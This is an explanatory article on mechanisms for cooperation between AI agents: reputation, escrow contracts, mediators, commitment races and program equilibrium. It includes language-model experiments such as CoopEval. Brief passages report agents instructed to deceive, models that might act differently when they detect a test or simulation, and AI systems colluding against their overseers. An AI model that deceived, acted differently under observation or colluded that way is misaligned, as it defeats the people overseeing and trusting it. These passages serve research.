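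Methods based on maximum flow don't need to decide which accounts are fake, but they need a network of trust between honest agents, which hardly exists yet. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* examined ratings on Ethereum and found that agents seldom rate one another and that the links between them are sparse. The researchers behind the May data passed their findings to the standard's developers but have not built or tested the repairs.

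### How much ratings matter to human sellers

Ratings have a moderate effect on sales in marketplaces where people trade. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Paul Resnick and colleagues had an established seller of vintage postcards sell matched items under its usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more when the seller used the established name. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu followed eBay sellers over time in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010). A typical seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before its first negative rating and were shrinking by 8% afterwards. Sellers with worse records were more likely to leave, and they received more complaints than usual just before leaving, which fits the idea that some cheat before they go.

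An 8% premium would not keep the data-cleaning provider honest for long. If starting over under a new name cut its price from $100 to $92, it would lose $8 per job, and at δ = 0.9 the discount would have to last about 17 periods to outweigh the $60 gain from cheating. eBay sellers had more to lose than the premium, because eBay could close their accounts, payment services could reverse some transactions, and a defrauded buyer could often identify the seller.

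## Contracts and mediators that change the incentives

A bad record does little to deter a provider that plans to leave the market, but contracts and mediators can make cheating unprofitable within a single deal. Game theorists have studied both for decades, and researchers have recently tried them on language models.

### A contract that makes the cheat pay

In the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players accept a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator an amount *f*.

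| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | *f*, 3 − *f* |
| A defects | 3 − *f*, *f* | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *f* by defecting. If B defects, A gets *f* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. When *f* is above 1, A does better by cooperating in both cases. At *f* = 1.5, for example, a lone defector gets 1.5 instead of 3. Any payment goes from one player to the other, so the contract doesn't reduce their combined payoff, and nobody pays if both cooperate.

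The data-cleaning job needs larger payments. If the client and provider act at the same time, the provider saves $60 by not delivering and the client saves $100 by not paying. Penalties just above those amounts are enough if each side expects the other to perform. To make performing the better choice whatever the other side does, both penalties must exceed $100, because a client that pays and receives nothing needs its whole $100 back.

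The contract still needs an evaluator to determine what each side did and a way to collect the payment. Between strangers, the most practical way is an escrow contract that already holds a deposit of at least *f* from each side.

### A mediator that acts for both sides

A mediator is a third party that players may choose to let act for them, following a plan it has made public. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). Their mediator cannot force anyone to use it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player that delegates alone.

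| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

A never gets less by delegating than by defecting, and gets more if B also delegates, so A doesn't need to trust B. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because if only one player switches to delegating, that player still gets 1.

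In general, a mediator's plan specifies a joint action, possibly a random one, for every group of players that might delegate. Players could also send the mediator detailed messages. But according to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that a "minimal" mediator, which lets players choose only whether to delegate, can achieve the same equilibria.

With more players, the plan has to deal with holdouts. Suppose three agents each have 1 point, which they can keep or put into a common pot. The pot grows by half and the three share it equally. If all contribute, each gets 1.5. If a mediator contributed for two agents that delegated to it while the third agent stayed out, the third would get 2, so it would stay out. The mediator therefore has to withhold the two contributions, which leaves the holdout with 1. But then one agent that is offline or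 badly programmed can reduce everyone's payoff from 1.5 to 1.

A mediator takes the action itself, so it does not have to collect fines afterwards. But it must control that action, and its operator must follow the published plan. A smart contract can be the mediator if the action is moving tokens. On the $100 job, a mediator could hold the client's money and the provider's finished table, then release both or return both, as an escrow service does. It could not clean the table itself if the provider failed to.

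Someone also has to write the mediator's plan. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a mediator that doesn't need a separate plan for each game. Each player submits its intended action and says whether the mediator may change it. The mediator then looks for changes that leave no delegating player worse off. If two players submit "defect" and both delegate, it can switch them to cooperation and raise each player's payoff from 1 to 2. The mediator has to know what every outcome is worth to each player, and a stranger may have reason to lie about that.

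The position paper *AI Mediators* (2025) argues for mediating even earlier, when companies design their agents, including their prompts, tools and underlying models, because the best design for one company's agent often depends on the agents it will meet.

### Why one-sided promises can fail

The contract above takes effect only if both players accept it. Alternatively, each player could make binding offers on its own, such as "I will pay you 2 if you cooperate". Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, showed that this can fail even when offers cost nothing to make and a third party enforces them perfectly.

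In one example, two people each decide whether to contribute to a shared project. Contributing costs 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each person, and the second is worth another 3 to each.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| A does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, neither can gain by holding back, and both end with 2. But A can do better by keeping B's promise in place and instead promising to pay B 1.10 for each contribution either of them makes. A's own contribution now costs it an extra 1.10, so A is certain not to contribute. B can contribute alone and end with −1 + 1.10 = 0.10, or hold back and get 0, so it contributes. A ends with 4 − 1.10 = 2.90 instead of 2, and their combined payoff falls from 4 to 3.

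B could make the same move against A. Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most it could secure if it alone could make offers. In this game, each player's solo payoff is 3, for a total of 6, but mutual cooperation produces only 4. No pair of offers can therefore sustain cooperation, because at least one player would gain by changing its offer.

The result depends on the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues cite it as showing that one-sided payments will not bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Jackson and Wilkie also give a version of the game in which such payments can. In the symmetric game used here, a player could defect, pay the other 1 to cooperate, and keep 3 − 1 = 2. That equals the payoff from mutual cooperation, so one-sided offers can just barely support it.

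The players in this model already make their offers simultaneously, so simultaneous offers don't solve the problem. One remedy is a joint contract that forbids further offers between the parties. Another is a third party that holds a bond. With only two players, B can cancel A's promise to pay 10 by promising to pay 10 back. If A has promised 10 to B and another 10 to a bondholder, B would have to pay back 20 to cancel both promises while receiving only 10. Jackson and Wilkie proved that adding such a third party, even one with no other part in the game, makes mutual cooperation possible whenever both players prefer it to some existing equilibrium.

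Limiting the payments that players can offer can also help. In earlier papers, cooperation was stable when players could pay only for the other side's contributions. Even then, a bad equilibrium may remain. In a game from Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005), the first player gains 3 by defecting against a cooperator but loses 5 by cooperating with a defector. A promise of 3 is enough to keep that player cooperating if it expects cooperation, but not if it expects defection.

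### The advantage of committing first

On an open blockchain, nobody can restrict agents to a particular set of offers. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, modelled what happens when players can deploy smart contracts that act for them. A contract rules out some of its owner's later moves, which can make an empty threat credible, as it did for the escrow client that demanded $150 from the provider.

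Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out that being able to deploy first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy an empty contract. On the $100 job, the deal goes ahead whoever moves first, but the first mover could take nearly all of the $80 gain. If the client moves first with a contract that pays $61 on delivery and bars its agent from ever paying more, the provider can earn $1 or nothing, so it accepts, and the client gains $79. If the provider moves first, it can bind itself to sell for no less than $139, and it gains $79 instead.

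The second side cannot always counter the first side's contract by deploying its own, because the first contract's terms can depend on the second contract. For example, the client's contract could block any purchase from a provider that has bound itself to a minimum price above $61.

Agents then have a reason to commit quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo warned in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that agents may bind themselves as early as possible, before they have thought carefully or learned much about each other, with disastrous results if their commitments clash. If the client commits to pay no more than $61 and the provider commits to accept no less than $139, they make no deal and lose the $80. If they commit to threats instead of prices, both could end up carrying them out.

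Designers can test for part of this problem. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if its equilibrium outcomes stay the same when players can make binding commitments one after another, in any order. A computer can check this efficiently for two players who can see every earlier move, but with more players the check is intractable in general. Only one of the two escrow designs they examined is Stackelberg resilient.

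There are three main replies to the worry about races, and each covers part of it.

Under joint acceptance, a contract has no force until everyone signs. An agent that calculates correctly will not sign for less than it would get without the contract, which is a payoff of 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But it might accept a contract that gives the proposer 2.8 and itself 1.2. Letting both sides propose contracts and vote on them weakens the advantage of whoever writes the first draft.

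Simultaneous commitment removes the reward for being slightly faster. Each agent can send a hash of its offer combined with a random number, and reveal the offer only after both hashes have arrived, so neither can tailor its offer to the other's. But both may still demand too much, and an agent may have bound itself elsewhere before the exchange began.

A conditional offer such as "I will cooperate if you do" protects the side that makes it, because that side gives up nothing if the other refuses. But two such offers can be circular, each depending on the other. Programs that read each other's code are one way to resolve this.

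### CoopEval: testing the mechanisms on language models

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with repeated play and reputation. They tested six language-model setups: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They instructed each model to maximise its own points, and replaced words such as "cooperate" with neutral labels so that a model could not simply respond to the name of an action.

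The models played four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** The payoffs are those in the tables above.
- **Public goods.** Three players decide whether to contribute to the common pot described earlier.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets its own price plus 2 and the other gets that price minus 2. Each therefore has a reason to undercut the other until both reach 2.
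- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and a model could see what had happened in the last three rounds. These conditions are enough to make cooperation rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains 1 point now, but if the partner then defects for three rounds, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points.

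Under the reputation mechanism, models met a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent games. A fuller version also showed the games of the partner's earlier partners.

For mediation, each model proposed a plan that specified one action for each possible number of delegators. The models then voted for all the plans they approved of, and the plan with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. Each model then chose whether to delegate or act for itself. The models voted on contracts in the same way. Each proposed contract attached a payment or a charge to each action, and the winning contract took effect only if every player signed it.

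The results below are averages across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Mean payoff | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
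| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation, at least as a Nash equilibrium, so the differences in results reflect how well the models used them. The gap between no mechanism and contracts is very large, but the order of neighbouring rows is less certain. For example, the difference between repetition and mediation is within their reported uncertainty (0.14 and 0.08, respectively).

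#### How the models handled each mechanism

Contracts required the least reasoning from models when they chose their final action. Once a good contract was in force, cooperating was often the best choice whatever the others did. This was true of 94% of the contracts proposed in the public goods game. Weaker models benefited too, since the group needed only one good proposal. With mediation, each model still had to recognize that delegating was wise, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

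Reputation did surprisingly badly. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners without a history. More information made matters slightly worse on average, perhaps because the models handled long histories poorly. This is a warning for agent marketplaces that plan to rely on ratings, although the models saw raw records of past games rather than a simple score.

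The averages also don't show how unevenly the models gained from contracts. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. It had probably signed contracts that lost it more points than it gained from cooperation. That average has an uncertainty of 0.62, so a few bad contracts may account for it. Even so, being able to refuse contracts protects an agent only if it can tell which ones to refuse.

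#### What simulated selection adds

The last column of the table comes from a simulation of users switching to models that score better. It starts with the six setups at equal shares and runs for 1,000 steps. At each step, a model's share grows in proportion to *e* raised to 0.1 times its payoff. If a model earns 1 point more than a rival, the ratio of its share to the rival's grows by about 10.5% per step and doubles in about seven steps.

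Without a mechanism, this process drives out cooperators. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, and the other models exploited it until it almost disappeared. With contracts or mediation, it is mostly models that defect or fail to delegate when cooperation would give them a higher payoff that lose share. The remaining models then mainly meet partners that also cooperate, which brings the average close to 1.

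This is encouraging because competition often rewards selfish behaviour. But the simulation changes only the mix of six existing setups, so it does not test whether anyone could build a new agent to exploit the survivors, as a dishonest provider would try to do.

#### How far the results carry over

Every player in CoopEval knew the exact payoffs and had at most four actions. The software observed each action without error and enforced every contract perfectly. In the data-cleaning job, the provider's costs are private, the parties can dispute what counts as "clean", and an evaluator can make mistakes or take bribes. If one party could enter several agents, it could also sway a group vote on contracts (a Sybil attack).

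Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times. They collected more than 50,000 decisions, so the overall averages are more reliable than the result for any one combination. Newer models have since replaced those they tested. More capable models might propose better contracts, but they might also be better at exploiting the other side through the contracts they write.

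### Agents in experimental markets

Experimental markets come closer to ordinary trade because agents have to search, bargain and choose among many offers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market with 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search tool gave them good options, but results worsened as the number of options grew. All the models also favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A business in such a market would profit from replying first even if it could not make binding commitments.

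In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In parallel runs that mixed stronger and weaker models, people with the weaker model got worse results but did not seem to notice.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite earlier experiments that also found more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. They expect this gap to matter more as agents bargain faster and in greater volume than people can. Joint acceptance offers limited protection against this, because the weaker agent may willingly sign the worse deal.

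*Project Deal* provides little evidence about commitment between strangers. The traders were colleagues who could find each other at work the next day, so a seller who kept both the money and the goods would have risked far more than the price of one item.

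## Program equilibrium: agents that read each other's code

If two agents each promise to cooperate once the other does, both can wait forever. Game theorists have found a solution in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and chooses the player's action. A computer can then carry out the rule "I will cooperate if you will."

### The game of submitting programs

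The standard version comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). It can start from any ordinary game, such as the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier. In that game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

1. Each player writes a program and submits it without seeing the other's.
2. Each program runs with the text of both programs as input and outputs an action, or a probability for each action.
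3. The players receive the payoffs that those actions earn in the original game.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so neither player can gain by changing only their own program. Several researchers had found the idea before Tennenholtz, the earliest in 1984, and they all proposed much the same program for the Prisoner's Dilemma: "If the other program's text equals mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

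Two copies of this program are in equilibrium. Their texts match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining copy defects. The player that switched then gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than 2. This holds however sophisticated the new program is, because the copy-checker compares texts and does not predict behaviour.

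Comparing exact text also makes the equilibrium fragile. If one programmer types an extra space, the texts differ, both programs defect and each player gets 1. Adding a comment to the code has the same effect, as noted in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). So does writing the rule as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", which means the same thing. Two companies that write their agents independently would almost never produce matching texts, so they would have to agree on the exact wording beforehand.

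### Which outcomes programs can support

Tennenholtz also determined which payoffs program equilibria can produce in general. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem. A set of payoffs, one for each player, is reachable if and only if it meets two conditions:

- **It is feasible.** Some choice of strategies produces these payoffs on average. The strategies may be random, but each player randomises independently.
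- **It is individually rational.** Each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can.

In symbols, player *i*'s payoff *v*ᵢ must satisfy *v*ᵢ ≥ min max *u*ᵢ, where the minimum is over the other players' strategies and the maximum is over *i*'s own actions. To reach such an outcome, all players submit the same program, which contains the agreed strategies and a punishment for each player. If the text of one player's program differs from the rest, the other programs carry out that player's punishment. The theorem also requires every program to halt, so Tennenholtz used a programming language without loops and gave a very low payoff to anyone who submits an invalid program.

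These conditions allow very unequal deals. In the simultaneous version of the $100 job, each side's minimax payoff is 0, because the other can always refuse to perform. Suppose the client's program pays and the provider's program delivers only 72% of the time, but each refuses to perform if the other side submits a different program. The client expects 140 × 0.72 − 100 = $0.80, and the provider expects 100 − 60 × 0.72 = $56.80. A side that deviated would get nothing, so this is also an equilibrium, although the honest deal would earn each side $40.

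Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a related result in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). Their commitment devices need not be programs, and each player remains free to play without committing. For two-player games, they also allow the players to correlate their actions. For example, if two agents prefer different message formats but both lose from a mismatch, a shared coin toss can give each its favourite half the time, while separate tosses would produce a mismatch half the time. Ordinary contracts are also conditional commitments, since each party's commitment to honour the terms depends on the other's, as *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes.

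### Programs that search for a proof

A program must respond to what the other program does, rather than how its code is typed, if a stray space is not to prevent cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

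FairBot can't be cheated as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because then no proof exists that a defector will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This is surprising because the first cooperates only if it can prove that the second will, which depends on whether the second can prove that the first will, and so on. That seems to create an endless regress that should lead both to defect.

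Let C be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". Anyone who reads the code can verify that if C is provable, then C is true, because a FairBot that finds a proof of C cooperates. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove this implication can also prove C.

The proof uses a helper sentence, S, defined as "If S is provable, then C is true." S refers to itself by a technique Kurt Gödel invented.

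1. Assume that S is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove the statement "S is provable".
2. Put "S is provable" together with S itself, and C follows. So the system can prove C.
3. By the fact about FairBot's code, a provable C is true. The assumption in step 1 has therefore led to C.
4. Steps 1 to 3 establish that if S is provable, then C is true. That is exactly what S says, so they amount to a proof of S.
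5. Since S now has a proof, S is provable, and C follows by step 4.

The system can carry out all five steps itself, so a finite proof of C exists. Each FairBot searches through finished proofs without having to run the other's search, and this proof satisfies both searches. Both FairBots therefore find it and cooperate. Neither player can gain by switching to another program, because FairBot would defect against any program that defects against it.

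The theorem's premise rarely holds, so the theorem does not make every statement provable. A consistent system that can handle ordinary arithmetic cannot prove for every statement that the statement is true if it is provable. It can prove this for C only because the programmers made FairBot's action depend on a proof of C.

FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, so extra spaces and comments no longer matter. But the outcome depends on what the program tries to prove. If a program instead defects only when it can prove that the other will defect, two copies of it will defect against each other, because the argument above works just as well with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. This happens even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

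Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied a variant in 2022 that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will too". Against a copy of itself, both halves of that statement are the same, so the proof takes one line and doesn't need Löb's theorem. Another variant, PrudentBot from Bárász and colleagues, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. It therefore defects against programs that cooperate with everyone and earns 3 from them, where FairBot earns 2. Defecting against such programs carries some risk. In *49*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan 2026), Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that a program that seems to cooperate with everyone may be a test, with another program observing how it is treated.

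No computer can search through all possible proofs, so a working FairBot has to stop at some maximum length. Critch showed that two such programs still cooperate if both allow long enough proofs, even if their limits differ. But finding a proof by trying every string is infeasible in practice, because an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 characters.

### Programs that simulate each other

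A program could instead run the other program and copy the result. This works if only one side does it. For example, if a client has already published its code, the provider can run that code and respond. If both sides do it, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action. When two such programs play each other, each simulation starts another until the ε chance comes up at some level. That level outputs "cooperate", and every level above copies it. The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move.

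To see whether cheating pays, suppose the other player submits a program that cooperates with probability *p*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so the other player earns

1 − *p* + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] = 1 + 2ε + *p*(1 − 2ε).

When ε is below one half, the other player's payoff rises with *p*, so their best choice is to always cooperate, which earns 2. At exactly one half, every value of *p* gives the same payoff, and above one half they do better by cheating. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. In the $100 job, ε has to be below 40% in the client's program and below about 29% in the provider's.

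A small ε protects the program against defectors but makes the chain of simulations longer. When the program plays a copy of itself, the chain's expected length is (1 − ε)/ε.

| ε | An unconditional defector earns | The program earns against that defector | Expected depth between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 99 |

If each level required a two-cent call to a language model, a depth of 99 would cost about $2 per side, which is affordable for a $100 job but unreasonable for a one-cent lookup. Filan called the back-and-forth wasteful. Oesterheld replied that a program that recognises the pattern could skip it by drawing the depth at random and computing the result directly.

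The method fails with three players because each program has to simulate two others. At ε = 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the number can grow without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, fixed this by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation remain, and each program passes a shortened version to its simulations, so they all stop. These programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minimax payoff. They also proved that without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot reach all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

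Strangers may choose different methods, so it helps that the methods are compatible. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that four programs cooperate with one another: FairBot, the variant from Critch and colleagues, PrudentBot and the simulation program. This requires PrudentBot to tolerate the simulation program's small chance of cooperating with a defector. The copy-checker cooperates with none of the four.

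### Proofs that a computer has checked

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues rebuilt the theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. Because Lean checks every proof, readers need to trust only ten basic definitions, rather than the agents.

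The project settled how DupocBot plays against CupodBot, which Critch and colleagues had left open. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with a limit on proof length. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") sounds more generous but defects against its copy. Duclaux and colleagues noticed that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other. The same swap turns any proof in their system into another valid proof of equal length, so the two programs' searches either both succeed or both fail, and the programs always take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates, which gives DupocBot 3 and CupodBot 0.

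They also corrected a claim by Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". Critch and colleagues had stated that this program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. In fact it defects against everyone, at least when it can search long enough proofs. If it finds a proof of the quoted sentence, it defects, so the "if" part is false and the whole sentence is true by default. Löb's theorem then guarantees that the proof exists. Since specialists can misread a one-sentence rule, a company should be careful about committing money based on one.

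Other match-ups remain undecided. One is between DupocBot and a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, which it recognises by its exact text. To cooperate, DupocBot would need a short proof that the other program's search for a match fails. Whether a short enough proof exists depends on an unsolved problem in logic about how long it takes a system to prove that it contains no short contradiction.

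### When agents see only part of the code

Real agents will seldom see each other's complete code, so Duclaux and colleagues modelled partial transparency. In their model, a program receives a probability for each program the other player might have submitted. It determines which of these it would cooperate with, and it cooperates if their combined probability reaches a threshold called the caution level.

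They proved that partial information about the other player's program is sometimes worthless. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks identical to the other side but takes whatever action the player prefers. The pure-strategy outcomes are then the same as in the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. An agent that others test on sample jobs could have this ability if it can tell the samples from the real job.

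Their computed example uses eight short programs. Each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. They measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that a signal removes. They then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common.

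With full transparency, every population ended in full cooperation. With partial transparency, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. At a caution level of 0.8, with signals based on the programs' behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every population reached it. Less cautious programs needed less transparency. At a caution level of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough with the same signals, and 0.07 was enough with signals based on code similarity. At a caution level of 1, only full transparency led to cooperation.

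The thresholds probably won't carry over to real markets, because they are specific to these eight programs. Some also depend on an assumption about the undecided match-ups. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no single clear threshold. A dishonest provider would also write its own program that looks cooperative but defects, rather than choose from a fixed list, and partial information stops helping in that case. The more general finding, that cooperation depends on how well each side can tell programs apart, is easier to believe because it agrees with the theorem. Duclaux and colleagues treat this finding as a warning, since AI systems could also use knowledge of each other's programs to collude against the people who oversee them.

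### Language models as authors and readers

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs played these games with access to each other's source code. The top three ignored the code and played randomly. Analysing an unfamiliar program was too hard for these programs. Language models can read code, which makes it more practical for agents to base their decisions on each other's code.

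*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and disguised the class names, and 84% when they had replaced all the names with meaningless strings. Models did worse on programs that act partly at random. Newer models are probably better, but this was an easy version of the task because the programs were not written to mislead a reader.

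Whether 88% accuracy is enough depends on how many providers are honest. Suppose a model judges honest and dishonest providers' programs correctly 88% of the time, and the client pays first whenever the model approves. If half the providers are honest, 88% of the approved ones deliver, which is above the 71% the client needs to break even. If only one provider in five is honest, 65% of the approved ones deliver, and the client loses money.

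Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi-K2 write programs for both sides. Over ten stages, each side could read the other's previous program before writing a new one. Some agents were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried more exploitation and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not do much better than their opponents. This may be partly because each program played many moves and its author could respond at the next stage, so a cheat faced retaliation that a stranger in a single deal would escape.

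In Glass's Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each strategy is a short document in ordinary English instead of code. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. The dictator's strategy can depend on the text of the recipient's strategy. A language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Glass tested nine strategies in all 81 pairings.

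Mirror, which shares with a recipient only if that recipient would share with it, won with 59.1 points. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. The scoring favours cooperation, since being shared with once makes up for sharing with about five others. Two other models from different companies judged the same pairings and agreed with the original decisions in 96% and 98% of cases, so the result doesn't depend on one model's judgment.

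Two copies of Mirror raise the old problem of circular promises. "Both share" and "both take" are equally consistent with the text, and the judging model picked sharing. Glass acknowledges that this choice came from the judge, not the strategy. Strangers on the open internet would have no common judge unless they appointed one. Otherwise, each side's own model would interpret the documents, and the deal would fail if either model concluded "both take". The judge also enforced its interpretation of every strategy, whereas a real provider could publish a generous document and then ignore it.

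### What each side would have to check

In the theory, the program that a player shows is the program that runs. In practice, a client would receive a file from the provider with no assurance that the provider's server runs it. Remote attestation can provide that assurance, although the 2025 attacks on secure hardware limit it. A smart contract provides it for code on a public blockchain, unless an administrator can replace the code.

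Even a genuine file may reveal little, because an agent's behaviour depends mainly on its language model, which consists of billions of numbers. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Oesterheld and Filan both treat the proof-based programs partly as a metaphor for agents that have good but imperfect beliefs about each other, but nobody has shown that Löb's theorem carries over to such beliefs.

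Simulation requires a copy of the model or permission to run it, though nobody has to understand how the model works. Most companies guard their best models, and the client's customer records might have to go into the simulation too. A model that can tell a simulation from a real deal may also behave differently in each. Full transparency is also bad for bargaining, because a provider that can read that the client would pay up to $140 has no reason to accept $100.

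The agents are therefore more likely to commit through a small program around the model. On the $100 job, the client's model could search, negotiate and inspect samples, while a program of perhaps a few dozen lines controls the money. Its rule might be: "Pay $100 into escrow if the provider's program is the agreed version and has locked its deposit. Otherwise, pay nothing." The provider can read these lines, test them and possibly prove some of their properties. The client can keep its model and its price limit secret, and can change the model without changing the commitment.

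In this setting, the copy-checker is less fragile than it first appeared, because two agents can choose the same published template and compare hashes, much as two companies sign the same standard contract. The agents need a shared library of templates and a way to confirm which one each is running, but they don't need to write identical code independently or rely on Löb's theorem.

A small program can control only what passes through it. It can withhold $100, but someone still has to judge the table, and the provider can still leak the customer records through another channel. If the program calls a language model to read the other side's code or documents, it is also vulnerable to prompt injection.

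### Choosing among many equilibria

Strangers also have to settle on the same equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because "always defect" is a best reply to itself. In the $100 job, any price from $60 to $140 can be part of an equilibrium if both programs accept only that price. But as in a commitment race, two programs that insist on incompatible prices make no deal.

FairBot and its relatives avoid this only because the Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious form of cooperation. In games with many forms, a program has to decide how to treat another program that cooperates slightly less than it would like. Oesterheld told Filan that the theory doesn't settle, for example, how harshly to punish a player that defects 5% more often. Punishing too harshly destroys good deals over small differences, while punishing too mildly encourages the other player to take more.

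Simulations in which more successful strategies spread have given mixed results. The populations simulated by Duclaux and colleagues nearly always reached cooperation under full transparency. But in the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, strong selection led to two different cooperative outcomes. From about 80% of starting mixes, the population ended up with mainly three strategies, one of which takes from anyone who shares with cheats, and unconditional sharers almost died out. From the other 20%, unconditional sharers persisted, and the other survivors included a strategy that punishes anyone who exploits them. The outcome depended mostly on how common the taking and punishing strategies were at the start.

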